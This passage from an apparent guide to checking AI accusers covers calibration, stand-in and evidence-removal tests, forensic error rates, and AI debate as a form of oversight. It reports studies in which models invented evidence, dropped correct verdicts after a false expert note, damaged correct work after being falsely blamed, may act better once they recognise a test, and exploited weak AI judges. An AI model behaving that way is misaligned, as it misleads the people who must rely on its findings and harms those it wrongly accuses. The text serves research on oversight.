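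On the moderation tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 71% for its verdicts but only 28% for its reasoning. Verdict scores were higher than reasoning scores in 22 of the 24 combinations of eight models and three kinds of task. There are only a few possible verdicts, so a model that has missed the evidence can still pick the right one. The models cited made-up facts in 12.6% of all runs.

Most of these models are no longer current, but the lesson for test design still applies. The overseer should grade the cited evidence as well as the verdict, and count a correct name with invented support as a failure, because in a real case the accused would have to answer the invented evidence.

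### Calibration

An average success rate counts every accusation equally, even though the AI may be much surer of some than others. Solved cases can show whether the AI is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right at every confidence level.

Suppose an accuser names 400 people in solved cases:

| Stated confidence | Accusations | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
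| 60% | 100 | 58 | 58% |
| 80% | 100 | 69 | 69% |
| 95% | 150 | 117 | 78% |
| 99% | 50 | 43 | 86% |

The accuser is well calibrated at 60% and overconfident above that. Its stated confidence is still useful for ranking accusations, because those with higher confidence are correct more often. An overseer who receives a new accusation with "95% confidence" should treat it as about 78% likely to be correct. This estimate is based on 150 cases and has a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 84%.

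Good calibration alone does not make an accuser useful. Suppose one accuser gives every accusation a 60% chance of being correct, and 60% of them are. Another gives half its accusations a 90% chance and the rest a 30% chance, and is right at those rates. Both are perfectly calibrated and right 60% of the time overall, but only the second helps an overseer choose which accusations to pursue.

The Brier score captures this difference. To calculate it, the overseer writes each stated confidence as a fraction, subtracts it from 1 if the accusation was correct or from 0 if it was wrong, squares the result, and averages the squares over all accusations. A lower score is better. The first accuser scores 0.24 and the second 0.15.

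The overseer needs a new table if the accuser moves from roster abuse to bribery, or if guilt becomes rarer in the population it searches.

### Why solved cases may be easier

Researchers often create test cases by planting an error, so that they know the answer for certain. Planted errors can be much easier to find than natural ones. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) tested one method on failures of Magentic-One, a team of AI agents. The method found the decisive step in 80.9% of cases when researchers had planted the error, but in only 31.0% when the failure had happened naturally. The planted cases also had much shorter logs, which probably explains part of the gap.

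The same warning sign was also much less accurate on natural cases than on planted ones. BLADE flags a decision when an agent seems to have misused information from an earlier step. A flagged decision was the decisive error 59.5% of the time on the planted cases, compared with 11.9% on the natural cases in Who&When. An overseer who learned from planted cases how far to trust these flags would overestimate their accuracy on natural cases by a factor of about five.

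Planted cases can contain traces that reveal the answer. In 636 of the 811 planted Magentic-One failures, the planted step was the only one whose text did not match its entry in a progress log. Guo and colleagues found this and removed the log before testing. An overseer should look for similar traces in old case files, such as a folder name that investigators added only after finding someone guilty.

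Real solved cases have a different bias, because people solve easy cases more often. Suppose an AI accuser is right in 95% of easy cases and 60% of difficult ones. It will be right in 91.5% of the solved cases used to test it if 90% of them are easy, but in only 70.5% of open cases if 30% of them are easy.

The recorded outcomes may be wrong too. If past misconduct panels tended to disbelieve officers with odd shift entries, an AI that shares this prejudice will agree with the panels and look accurate. Nautil shows how unreliable an answer key can be when an AI writes it. The server failures had no official reports, so GPT-6 Sol decided which had enough evidence to close. When it later investigated 39 of the test cases it had labelled closed, this time without help, it closed only five. Bi and colleagues therefore left the server failures out of their main results.

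A model may also have read about a solved case during training. The researchers removed names, dates and places from the Nautil reports, but an unusual accident may still be recognisable. Cases resolved after the model's training ended are safer. Better still, an overseer can store the accuser's verdicts on open cases and grade those verdicts once investigators find the answer by other means. This takes longer and leaves out cases that nobody ever solves, but the accuser cannot have seen the answers.

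### Error rates in forensic science

Forensic science has dealt with this problem for decades, because examiners who compare fingerprints or bullets by eye rely on judgement that other people cannot fully inspect. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) advised the US government that the only way to establish such a method's reliability is to measure how often examiners get the right answer. PCAST called this a black-box test because the testers do not need to know how an examiner reaches a conclusion.

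Few methods had been through enough of these tests. PCAST found clear evidence of reliability for two methods, a single well-designed test for one, and no well-designed tests for three. For another, the tests had established reliability only within a certain range. According to Judicature's *How trial judges should think about forensic science evidence*, test data do not provide a reliable basis for estimating the accuracy of most forensic methods that American courts have admitted.

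The tests that existed showed that errors were more common than many people believed. In an FBI fingerprint study, examiners declared a false match in about one of every 600 comparisons of prints from different people. In a Miami-Dade police study, the rate was about one in 24. Allowing for chance, the council put the highest plausible rates at one in 306 and one in 18. Many of the Miami-Dade errors may have been clerical, but a clerical error can also send an innocent person to prison.

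Test design had an even larger effect for firearms. In some early studies, the right gun was always among the candidates, so examiners could work by elimination, and about one conclusion in 5,000 was a false match. In a later study without that help, the rate was one in 66. That rate excludes "inconclusive" answers, which examiners gave in about a third of comparisons between different guns. Including them changes the rate to one in 99. An overseer should ask for both figures, since an accuser can lower its error rate by declining the hard cases.

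#### Blind tests in working laboratories

American laboratories must take regular proficiency tests to stay accredited, but analysts usually know when they are being tested. *Blind testing in firearms* notes that the tests may be easier than real work and that analysts may behave differently during them, so the results may overstate their accuracy.

The Houston Forensic Science Center mixes fake cases with real ones. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the center's quality staff prepare evidence with a known answer and submit it through the usual channels, in fields from toxicology to fingerprints. The staff submitted 973 samples in the programme's early years. Analysts completed 901 of them and recognised fewer than 6% of those as tests.

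In the firearms section, examiners completed 51 blind cases between December 2015 and June 2021 and reached no false conclusions. But they answered "inconclusive" in 40.3% of the comparisons where the correct answer was a definite yes or no. By the rule of three, the error rate could still be as high as about 6% of cases.

An overseer can test an AI accuser in the same way, by mixing solved cases into its normal work in the same format as the others. If the test cases arrive separately, the system may treat them differently, or its operators may take more care over them. An AI system can work through thousands of cases, whereas the Houston examiners needed more than five years for 51. The supply of solved cases, particularly ones about people whom investigators have reliably cleared, is more likely to limit the test than the system's speed.

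Test results may not hold once the process changes, as in the child benefit case. The overseer should so keep some solved cases that the supplier has never seen, and test the AI on them again whenever the supplier changes the model, its instructions or the records it searches. Someone also has to keep a list of the test cases, so that nobody mistakes one for a real accusation and suspends an officer.

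## Changing the evidence to see whether the accusation changes

An accuser that is usually right about solved cases can still be wrong about the current one. To test a single accusation, an overseer can change one thing in the evidence the accuser reads, run the accuser again and compare the answers. The overseer does not have to read all the evidence to do this. The test would be hard to do with a human detective, who would remember the first answer, but an AI system can start every run with no memory of the others.

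Some answers change by chance. *When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested language models on 300 pairs of cases that differed only in punctuation or a synonym, and the decisions differed in about 5% of the pairs. An overseer should run the accuser on the original file perhaps 20 times before changing any evidence. If the accuser names the suspect in 19 of those runs, and in 18 of 20 runs on the changed file, there is no sign that the change mattered.

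### Putting stand-ins in the suspect's place

Suppose an accuser has named a police sergeant for roster abuse. The overseer picks 99 stand-ins known to be innocent and gives the accuser each one's records in a separate session, with the same question and instructions. If it accuses ten of them, its accusation of the sergeant is weak evidence. In the invented police force, where 1% of officers are guilty, the sergeant's probability of guilt would be at most about 9%.

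If it accuses none of them, the false accusation rate may still be above zero. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound is about 3%. When guilt is rare, even 3% is a lot:

| Stand-ins, if the accuser names none of them | Upper bound on the false accusation rate | Probability of guilt at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 3% | 25% |
| 299 | 1% | 50% |
| 999 | 0.3% | 77% |
| 2,999 | 0.1% | 91% |

The last column assumes a base rate of 1% and an accuser that names every guilty officer. Running 2,999 files may take little compute, but few forces have that many comparable sergeants who have been reliably cleared.

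If the accuser gives scores, the overseer can also rank the sergeant among the 99 stand-ins. A sergeant who is no different from them has a 1 in 100 chance of ranking first. Concluding that a sergeant who ranks first is 99% likely to be guilty would be the prosecutor's fallacy, since about 99 of the force's 9,900 innocent officers would also rank first in such a group. The ranking is also worthless if the accuser found the sergeant by searching the whole force for the highest score, because then the sergeant will outrank any 99 colleagues whether or not the sergeant is guilty. The overseer would then need to rank everyone again on records from a different period.

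Stand-ins must have about as many records as the suspect. Suppose one record in 10,000 looks suspicious by coincidence. An innocent sergeant with 40,000 records has a 98% chance of having at least one such record, compared with 33% for a constable with 4,000. The stand-ins' roles must also match the suspect's. Constables who cannot edit other people's shifts will not have the kind of entry that made the sergeant look guilty, so the accuser could clear all 99 of them and still accuse most innocent sergeants.

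Adding more stand-ins does not make up for choosing them poorly. *The impact of fillers on lineup performance* reports simulations of police line-ups in which an innocent suspect looked more like the culprit than the other members did. When the others were poor or fair matches to the culprit, changing the size of the line-up from one person to as many as 12 had no effect.

The weakness of the test is that someone has to know the stand-ins are innocent. If the overseer picks 99 officers at random from a force where 1% are guilty, there is a 63% chance that at least one is guilty. An accusation against a stand-in therefore deserves a quick check before the overseer counts it as an error.

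Stand-ins can also show that an accuser is blaming a position rather than a person. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), AI agents working in a chain had to identify the link where an error had entered. When the error was a missing document, agents running on GPT-4.1 Mini, an old model, blamed the first link in 95% of cases, regardless of where the error had entered. They could have left the answer blank but almost never did. If an overseer put a blameless agent first, such an accuser would probably blame it.

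### The filler-control method in forensic science

Forensic examiners usually compare a mark from a crime scene with a single sample, the suspect's, and may know other details of the case, which can change their conclusions. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements after learning that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

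In the filler-control method, the examiner receives the suspect's sample together with fillers, which are samples known not to match, and does not know which is which. An examiner who matches a filler to the crime scene evidence has made a mistake. In the usual procedure, a similar mistake about the suspect could go unnoticed for years.

In a 1987 experiment, students trained in hair comparison had an error rate of 30.4% when they saw one suspect's hair and 3.8% when they saw a line-up. But none of the suspects' hairs really matched, so the experiment could not show whether line-ups make examiners miss true matches.

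In *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* (2025), Rath, Rocha and colleagues tested both kinds of error. They had 347 undergraduates compare fingerprints, using either the suspect's print alone or the suspect's print among three fillers:

| Result | Suspect's print alone | With three fillers |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent suspects matched to the crime scene | 36% | 13% |
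| Guilty suspects matched to the crime scene | 68% | 38% |
| Likelihood ratio of a match, in favour of guilt | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Likelihood ratio of "no match", in favour of innocence | 2.0 | 1.3 |

The fillers protected innocent suspects by attracting false matches, not by making the students more careful. When no print matched, students with fillers declared a match 73% of the time, twice as often as students without them, but they usually picked a filler. They were also overconfident, even though they learned of their mistake each time they chose a filler. Their confidence in their matches exceeded their accuracy by 28 percentage points, compared with less than one point for the other group. An experiment with 105 forensic science students had similar results.

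Professionals may behave differently. In *The impact of evidence lineups on fingerprint expert decisions*, 43 experienced examiners made fewer correct identifications and gave more inconclusive answers with fillers. Errors were rare, but the fillers occasionally revealed one that would otherwise have stayed hidden. In two experiments in *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias*, fillers consistently reduced the effect of suggestive information about the case. They also worked when examiners used them only to verify a match.

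Rath and colleagues think fillers lower accuracy partly because they make the comparison harder. They suggest giving the examiner two separate pairs instead, one from the case and one with a known answer, though nobody had tested this. An overseer can do much the same with an AI accuser by giving it each stand-in's file in a separate session.

### Changing only the names

An overseer can also keep the evidence the same and change only whom it concerns. Basu and Chakraborty did this with 11 models and hypothetical decisions in ten fields, including criminal justice and hiring. Swapping names and other signs of race or gender changed 2.2% of decisions, no more than chance would produce. Changing the prestige of a source changed 5.8% of decisions on average, but 22.6% in finance. An overseer checking an accusation may therefore learn more by changing who made the complaint than by changing the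 name of the accused.

Counting how many verdicts change can miss a bias, however, because it ignores the direction of the changes. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, took 11,270 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault. They rewrote each one to vary whether the writer and the other person were men or women. Changing one person's gender altered 5.2% to 19.1% of verdicts, depending on the model. Random changes should favour men and women equally, but 64% to 73% of the changes favoured women.

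The gender of the person affected mattered more than the gender of the person being judged. Making the writer a woman reduced the odds of blame by 9% to 52%, while making the other person a woman multiplied those odds by 2.7 to 9.2. An overseer who swaps names should therefore swap the victim's as well as the suspect's. The four models are not the newest, and whether someone was rude to a partner is more a matter of opinion than whether an invoice was forged.

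### Asking about a date or place where nothing happened

Suppose an AI accuser reports that a suspect was near a warehouse on the night of a burglary. The overseer asks it the same question about 20 nights without a burglary, on the same weekday and at the same hour. It is worrying if the accuser places the suspect near the warehouse every time. For example, Cybercheck gave the same location and accuracy figure for a murder suspect on the wrong date.

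The results from the quiet nights also limit how strong the evidence can be. For an innocent suspect, the night of the burglary was like any other, so the quiet nights show how often the accuser would place an innocent suspect at the warehouse. If it does so on 18 of the 20 nights, the likelihood ratio is at most about 1.1. If it does so on one, the ratio could be about 20. If it never does, the upper bound on the rate is still 14%, so we can count on a ratio of only about 7, and that assumes the accuser would certainly have placed a guilty suspect there.

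To test places, the overseer can ask who stole from a warehouse that has lost nothing. An accuser that names someone is inventing culprits.

The date test cannot distinguish a broken accuser from an accurate one that is tracking someone who works next door. In either case, being near the warehouse proves little. A more serious weakness is that a burglar may have been there on a supposedly quiet night, either to look at the locks before the burglary or to steal something that nobody missed.

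### Removing the decisive items

In the case of the procurement officer accused of selling a rival's bid, the accuser relied on a payment, a login and a message. The overseer deletes all three records and runs the accuser again. As a control, the overseer restores them and deletes three other records from the same sources. The overseer also has to remove the deleted records' entries from any index, because a visible gap would be a clue.

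If the accuser names the officer equally often in both versions, the accusation does not depend on those three records, and confirming them would not confirm the accusation. Removing one record at a time shows how much the accusation depends on each. By the earlier calculation, the probability of guilt should fall to about 50% without the payment. If the accuser still puts it at 99%, it is either not using the payment or using something it has not cited.

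Bi and colleagues found that Gemini 3.8 Flash still closed 93% of determined cases after they removed the records behind the conclusion. They also removed 40% and 75% of those records to see whether closures declined gradually. The method's main weakness is that an accusation that survives the deletion may still be justified. In 42 of the 62 cases they altered, a check suggested that other records might repeat something they had deleted. The accuser may also have had enough other evidence to reach the same conclusion properly. When an accusation survives, the overseer should ask which records it now rests on and test those next.

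### Telling the accuser that investigators suspect someone else

For this test, the overseer runs the accuser on the file once with no suspicion mentioned, once with a note that investigators suspect Ames, and once with the same note about Baker, a colleague. If the accuser names whichever person the note names, it is repeating the investigators' opinion.

Recent models can be swayed by someone else's supposed opinion even when they can check the facts themselves. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, asked four AI judges whether other AI agents had completed their tasks. The judges could run code, open files and query databases. The researchers then added one false sentence saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. This sentence overturned up to 40% of a judge's previously correct verdicts, depending on the judge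 and the type of task. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about 10%.

In 67% to 75% of their harmful reversals, the two Claude models in the test investigated as before, stated the correct conclusion and then gave the expert's verdict instead. They rarely failed because they had investigated too little. They also changed their verdicts more often in runs where they had investigated for longer, though harder cases may explain both the longer investigations and the changed verdicts. In four of the five sets of tasks, it was easier to make judges condemn good work than approve bad work, and condemning good work is the more dangerous error for an accuser to make.

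Brown and colleagues also varied the wording of the note for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a claim that an error was present had far more effect than a request to check for one. An overseer who has to pass on a concern should therefore phrase it as a request to check.

A warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable cut the harmful reversals from 18% to 5%. But with the warning, the note corrected only 12% of wrong verdicts, down from 30%. This points to a weakness of the test, since an accuser can pass it by ignoring every tip, including the good ones. The test also covers only suspicion that someone has written down. If investigators who suspect Ames chose the records, most of the file will be about Ames whatever is in the note.

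A safer design hides the suspicion from most of the system. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes one for software faults in self-driving heavy vehicles, where the person who reports a fault often has a theory about its cause. All the AI analysts receive a neutral description of the symptoms, and each works in its own session. Only a separate evaluator sees the theory, and it must look for evidence for and against it.

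Suggestion can also affect an accused AI agent. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) had agents complete or inherit correct work, then falsely blamed that work for a later problem. The agents could not settle the claim themselves. Of the 14 models tested, the worst-performing model damaged the correct work in 60% of runs. One agent removed a website's valid security certificate settings after recognising that this would take down the site's secure connections. An agent's admission of fault is therefore weak evidence that it was at fault.

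### Shuffling the evidence

An overseer should vary the order of the records in every test, because order alone can change the answer. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026), six AI judges decided whether to allow actions that software agents had proposed. Their decisions differed in 7% to 47% of comparisons when the same evidence came in two random orders, and in at most 2.8% when the order stayed the same. Whenever the order changed the decisions of the two most stable judges, they allowed the action in one order and blocked it in another.

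No single order of evidence is best for every model. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025) found that shuffling witness statements improved GPT-4o's results and worsened Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Simulated AI jurors in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) formed early impressions that were hard to change, so an AI accuser that always reads the complaint first may consistently give the reply too little weight. If the AI makes an accusation in only 11 of 20 random orderings of the evidence, the overseer should treat it as undecided.

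### When the accuser recognises the test

All these tests assume that the accuser treats the altered file like a real one. A model may have learned in training that two files identical except for a name are a test of bias, and may answer more carefully than it would in ordinary work. It may also detect the alteration because a stand-in's file contains no complaint, or because no police report exists for the quiet night. The test will then make the accuser look better than it is.

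*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) tests for this kind of show of good behaviour by comparing models' decisions when the prompt states a person's race or gender with their decisions when a puzzle or a name only implies it. An overseer can also test indirectly, by changing the details that suggest who someone is and leaving out any label that would make the purpose of the test obvious.

Blinding makes tests harder to recognise. The overseer replaces names with neutral codes, except when testing the effect of names. The stand-ins' files should have the same format, length and kinds of notes as the suspect's. If the suspect's file contains a complaint, every other file needs a comparable one. The overseer should mix the altered files in with ordinary work, as with the solved cases used to measure accuracy, and the staff who run the system should not know which files are altered.

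The overseer can check the blinding before relying on it. Someone who does not know the case looks at groups of ten files, one for the real suspect and nine for stand-ins in each group, and guesses which is real from the format and notes alone. If the guesses are right much more often than one time in ten, the accuser could probably tell too.

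## Having a second AI system argue for the accused

Changing the evidence can show that an accusation is fragile, but it does not find the innocent explanation. Finding it requires another search of the same records, which the overseer can assign to a second AI system, the defender.

### How the procedure works

The accuser hands over its final accusation and evidence trail. The defender gets the same access to the records and the same amount of computing time, and looks for errors, innocent explanations and other suspects. Each system then answers the other, but only by pointing to records. They stop when they have narrowed the disagreement to a few records that a person can read. A judge, who may be the overseer, reads those records and decides which system is right about them.

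Suppose the accuser reports that a council's procurement officer secretly owns one of its contractors. The case depends on linking the officer's staff file to an entry in the company register, which lists a director with the same name and month and year of birth. The defender searches the register and finds three other directors who also match, so the match does not show that the director is the officer. The accuser replies that the director's address is the building where the officer lived until 2021. The defender then finds 60 other companies at that address, because an accountant on the ground floor registers clients' companies there.

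The two systems now disagree only about whether the director's address was the accountant's office or the officer's old flat. The judge can settle this by getting the director's original appointment form and comparing it with the staff file. If the form gives the flat, the link is probably right. If it gives the office, the address adds almost nothing, and the accuser has only a name and birth month that four directors share.

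An accusation that survives the defender's challenge is much more believable only if the defender usually defeats false ones. In the invented police force, an officer with the roster pattern is 34% likely to be guilty. Suppose the defender gets the judge to reject 70% of false accusations and 5% of true ones. Surviving then has a likelihood ratio of 95% ÷ 30%, or about 3.2, which raises the probability of guilt to 62%. If the defender defeats only 10% of false accusations and still 5% of true ones, the probability rises to 35%. The overseer can measure both rates on solved cases.

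### The theory of debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this kind of debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. Neither has to defend a lie, and both may give the same answer. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

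The paper supports the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much work different problems take. Let *H* be a judge who can check only simple things, and *q* the question:

- With one adviser, the judge can accept an answer if some piece of evidence *x* proves it, written ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*). A bribe is like this, because one payment record may be enough.
- With an adviser and an opponent, the judge can accept an answer if there is an argument *x* that holds up against every reply *y*, written ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*).

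The claim that nobody else fits has no short proof, but if it is false, an opponent can refute it by naming one other person who fits. If the opponent has searched thoroughly and names nobody, the judge has some reason to believe the claim. With more turns, perfect debaters could settle any problem in a very large class called PSPACE, which includes perfect play in many board games.

One of the paper's examples is a dispute about how many prime numbers are below some limit, and the same method works for records. Suppose the accuser claims that 4,120 of ten million payments went to shell companies. It must also give the count for each half of the payments. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong, and the defender picks out a wrong one. The accuser then splits that half in two, and after at most 24 splits the two systems are arguing about a single payment, which the judge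 can look up. But this works only if the defender can tell which half is wrong, and the theory assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

### A judge who saw six pixels

Irving and colleagues tried the idea on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that never saw a whole picture. Two programs that did see it argued before the judge, one for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing one pixel of the digit until the judge had six, and could not fake a pixel.

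The judge alone recognised 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. After a debate, it sided with the honest program in 88.9% of cases. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The results with and without debate are not fully comparable, because the judge chose from ten digits when alone but only two in a debate. However, the experiment tried all nine wrong digits for each picture and counted a win for the liar if any of them fooled the judge.

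The lying program had to name its digit before any pixel was revealed. Without that rule, the honest program won only 74.4% of the six-pixel debates. An accuser that can switch from bribery to negligence halfway through a debate has a similar advantage, so it should have to submit its final accusation before the debate starts.

The liar was especially good at passing off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues think this is because the programs could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so the honest program could not point to a blank spot where an 8 would have had a line. Similarly, an AI defending the accused needs to be able to show the judge that a record is missing.

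### Experiments with language

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had pairs of language models argue about science-fiction stories that the judges had not read. Each model defended a different answer to a question about the story, and software marked which of their quotations were genuine. People judged correctly 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 78% after questioning a single AI adviser that was as likely to argue for the wrong answer as for the right one. AI judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive. When people got a debate wrong, it was usually because the model defending the correct answer had argued weakly, often by choosing poor quotations.

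The judges in that experiment could not see the evidence themselves. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with a single adviser on nine kinds of task, using AI models as judges. Debate did better on all nine. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was slightly better or no better than letting the judge answer unaided.

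Those models are old, and later results are still mixed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate beat a single adviser by 10% overall when people judged disputed factual claims. People with mainstream beliefs gained 15.2%, but sceptics who started out wrong gained only 4.7%.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, and deliberately included about as many people with false beliefs as with true ones. The table compares their results with those of Khan and colleagues:

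| Judges | Before or without help | After one adviser | After a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models, Khan and colleagues | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People, Carro and colleagues | 51% (adviser group), 41% (debate group) | 49% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Carro and colleagues | 84% (adviser), 85% (debate) | 77% | 79% |

The people in the 2026 debates improved by 16 percentage points, but they started lower than the adviser group, and the two groups finished only nine points apart. With two possible answers, 58% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several people's answers after the debate, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy to 65%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%.

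#### Debates about who is guilty

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to an accusation. Two AI models debated a detective puzzle, one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose between the two suspects. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to use a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy.

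The tricks moved 8.6% of judgements towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9% to 14.2%). This figure may overstate the effect of such tricks in general, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had changed at least one AI model's verdict.

People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But the speaking order was fixed within each of the four puzzles, so two of the puzzles may have been harder. People who explained their choice by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others who gave explanations. This fits a procedure in which the judge opens the disputed records, but it doesn't prove that pointing people towards physical evidence would help. The people in this experiment had only the debaters' accounts of the case.

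#### One critique may be enough

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, and a critic said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model judged the solution. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two. It helped mainly by stopping judges from accepting wrong solutions.

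The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's points instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to be sure of this. An update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added mathematics problems and found that the judge also needs a minimum level of ability.

Removing the replies made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave most of the benefit. An overseer with little time can therefore start with one written defence and check its points. A longer exchange is still useful when each answer leads to a new record, as with the company director's address.

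### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a serious problem they found in human debates about physics. A dishonest debater could build a long argument that both debaters knew was wrong, but neither could find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

One example uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors, but finding them could take longer than anyone has. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no factors below some point and none above that point. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater cannot say which without finding a factor. Splitting the range further does not help, because almost every smaller claim that the judge checks will be true.

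An accusation with many steps can have the same problem. Suppose the accuser follows a bribe through 200 transfers between companies and must identify the owner correctly at each one. If each step has a 99.5% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all 200 are right is about 37%. The defender can truthfully say that the accusation is probably wrong even though each step is probably right.

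That answer does not help a judge much, because a defender could say it about any long accusation, true or false. If one of the 200 steps is wrong and the judge checks ten at random, there is a 95% chance that all ten are right. The defender may have good reason to think the officer is innocent, such as experience with thousands of similar files, but be unable to express it in a form the judge can check.

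This can happen even if the accuser is honest. If no real path connects the contractor to the officer, a system that searches for any path will tend to find one that contains a mistake. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust a large argument only if it is still small enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough to survive several. An overseer should ask for an accusation that meets one of these conditions.

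### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, offer a partial solution in which the defender does not have to find the flaw. Applied to an accusation, it would work like this:

1. The accuser (the prover) splits its claim into a few smaller claims.
2. The defender (the estimator) states how probable the smaller claims are.
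3. The accuser picks one and says whether the defender's probability is too high, too low or about right. It then splits that claim in turn.
4. When a claim is simple enough, the judge checks it directly.

The accuser earns more the further the defender's probability was from the truth, but only if it correctly said whether the probability was too high or too low. Suppose there are 100 smaller claims, one of them is false, and neither system knows which. The defender gives each claim a 99% probability of being true, and also says that one of the 100 is false, so the whole accusation fails. The accuser will probably pick a true claim, for which the defender's probability was only one percentage point too low, and will earn almost nothing, so it no longer benefits from hiding a flaw where nobody can find it.

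#### What the proof assumes

The paper proves that a truthful accuser can guarantee itself a minimum average reward against any defender, if the accuser knows the answers to all the smaller claims and its argument is stable. It also proves, without requiring stability, that for any accuser, some defender with somewhat more computing power can limit the accuser's average reward according to how often its accusations are right.

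An argument is stable if small errors in the smaller claims cause only a small error in the conclusion. If each smaller claim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, then

probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ *ρ* × *ε*

where a low *ρ* means a stable argument. In the chain of 200 transfers, one wrong step is enough to break the accusation, so *ρ* is 200. With a 0.5% chance of error per step, the limit is 100%, which guarantees nothing. Now suppose that an accusation rests on nine records, any five of which would be enough. At least five must be wrong for it to fail, so *ρ* is 9 ÷ 5, or 1.8. With the same chance of error per record, the accusation has at most a 0.9% chance of failing.

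The method rejects an accusation if the only argument for it is unstable, even if the accusation is true. This protects innocent people but would also let some guilty people go.

Another limit of the proof is that it assumes the judge's final checks are correct. The proof is also about averages, so systems trained under these rules should learn to answer truthfully in most cases, but the judge may still be wrong about a particular person. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses debate as part of an argument that an AI system is safe, but that argument assumes that some errors are tolerable, which is not true when deciding whether to arrest someone. A July 2026 revision of the proof corrected an error in how the original main theorem defined stability. The paper presenting the proof leaves experiments with language models to future work.

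### Objections to debate

**The better arguer may win, whatever the truth.** Liu and colleagues' results support this objection. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also reports that AI models were equally persuasive for true and false claims when people were unsure of the answer. False claims were less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth, and an overseer who cannot read the records has little reason to be confident. However, people in that study talked with one AI model, without an opponent, which can expose a false claim.

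The overseer can test for this by running the debate again with the two systems' roles swapped. If the accusation wins when system A makes it and loses when system B does, the result depends on which system is arguing. Limiting the length of each statement and varying who speaks first also help. Training systems through debate might make them more honest, but the evidence is mixed. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Carro and colleagues, 2026) found that this training made models less likely to exploit flaws in how they were scored, while Wells and colleagues found that debaters also learned to exploit a weak AI judge.

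**Both systems may miss the same errors.** AI models tend to make the same mistakes, and both will accept a false record if nothing contradicts it. Debate makes such a record harder to catch, because the judge reads only what the systems dispute and never sees what both accept. The overseer should check every decisive item against its original, even if the defender doesn't object to it.

**The judge may prefer the simpler story.** "The officer took a bribe" is easier to follow than an explanation that involves an accountant, a shared address and three people with the same name. To counter this, the judge can decide each disputed fact separately, such as which address is on the form, instead of choosing between two stories. The overseer can then work out the probability of guilt from those answers. This reduces human bias but does not remove it.

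**Real accusations are harder to judge than the questions in the experiments.** Khan and colleagues' stories were about 7,000 tokens long (roughly 5,000 words), and the questions had known answers. In the detective puzzles, one of the two suspects was always guilty, but a real search may accuse someone when nobody did anything wrong. None of the experiments described here had two systems search millions of records. An overseer should therefore first test the whole procedure on solved cases, including some with no culprit, and on some cases that investigators could not resolve, and should let the judge answer "undecided".

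### A fresh investigation that never sees the accusation

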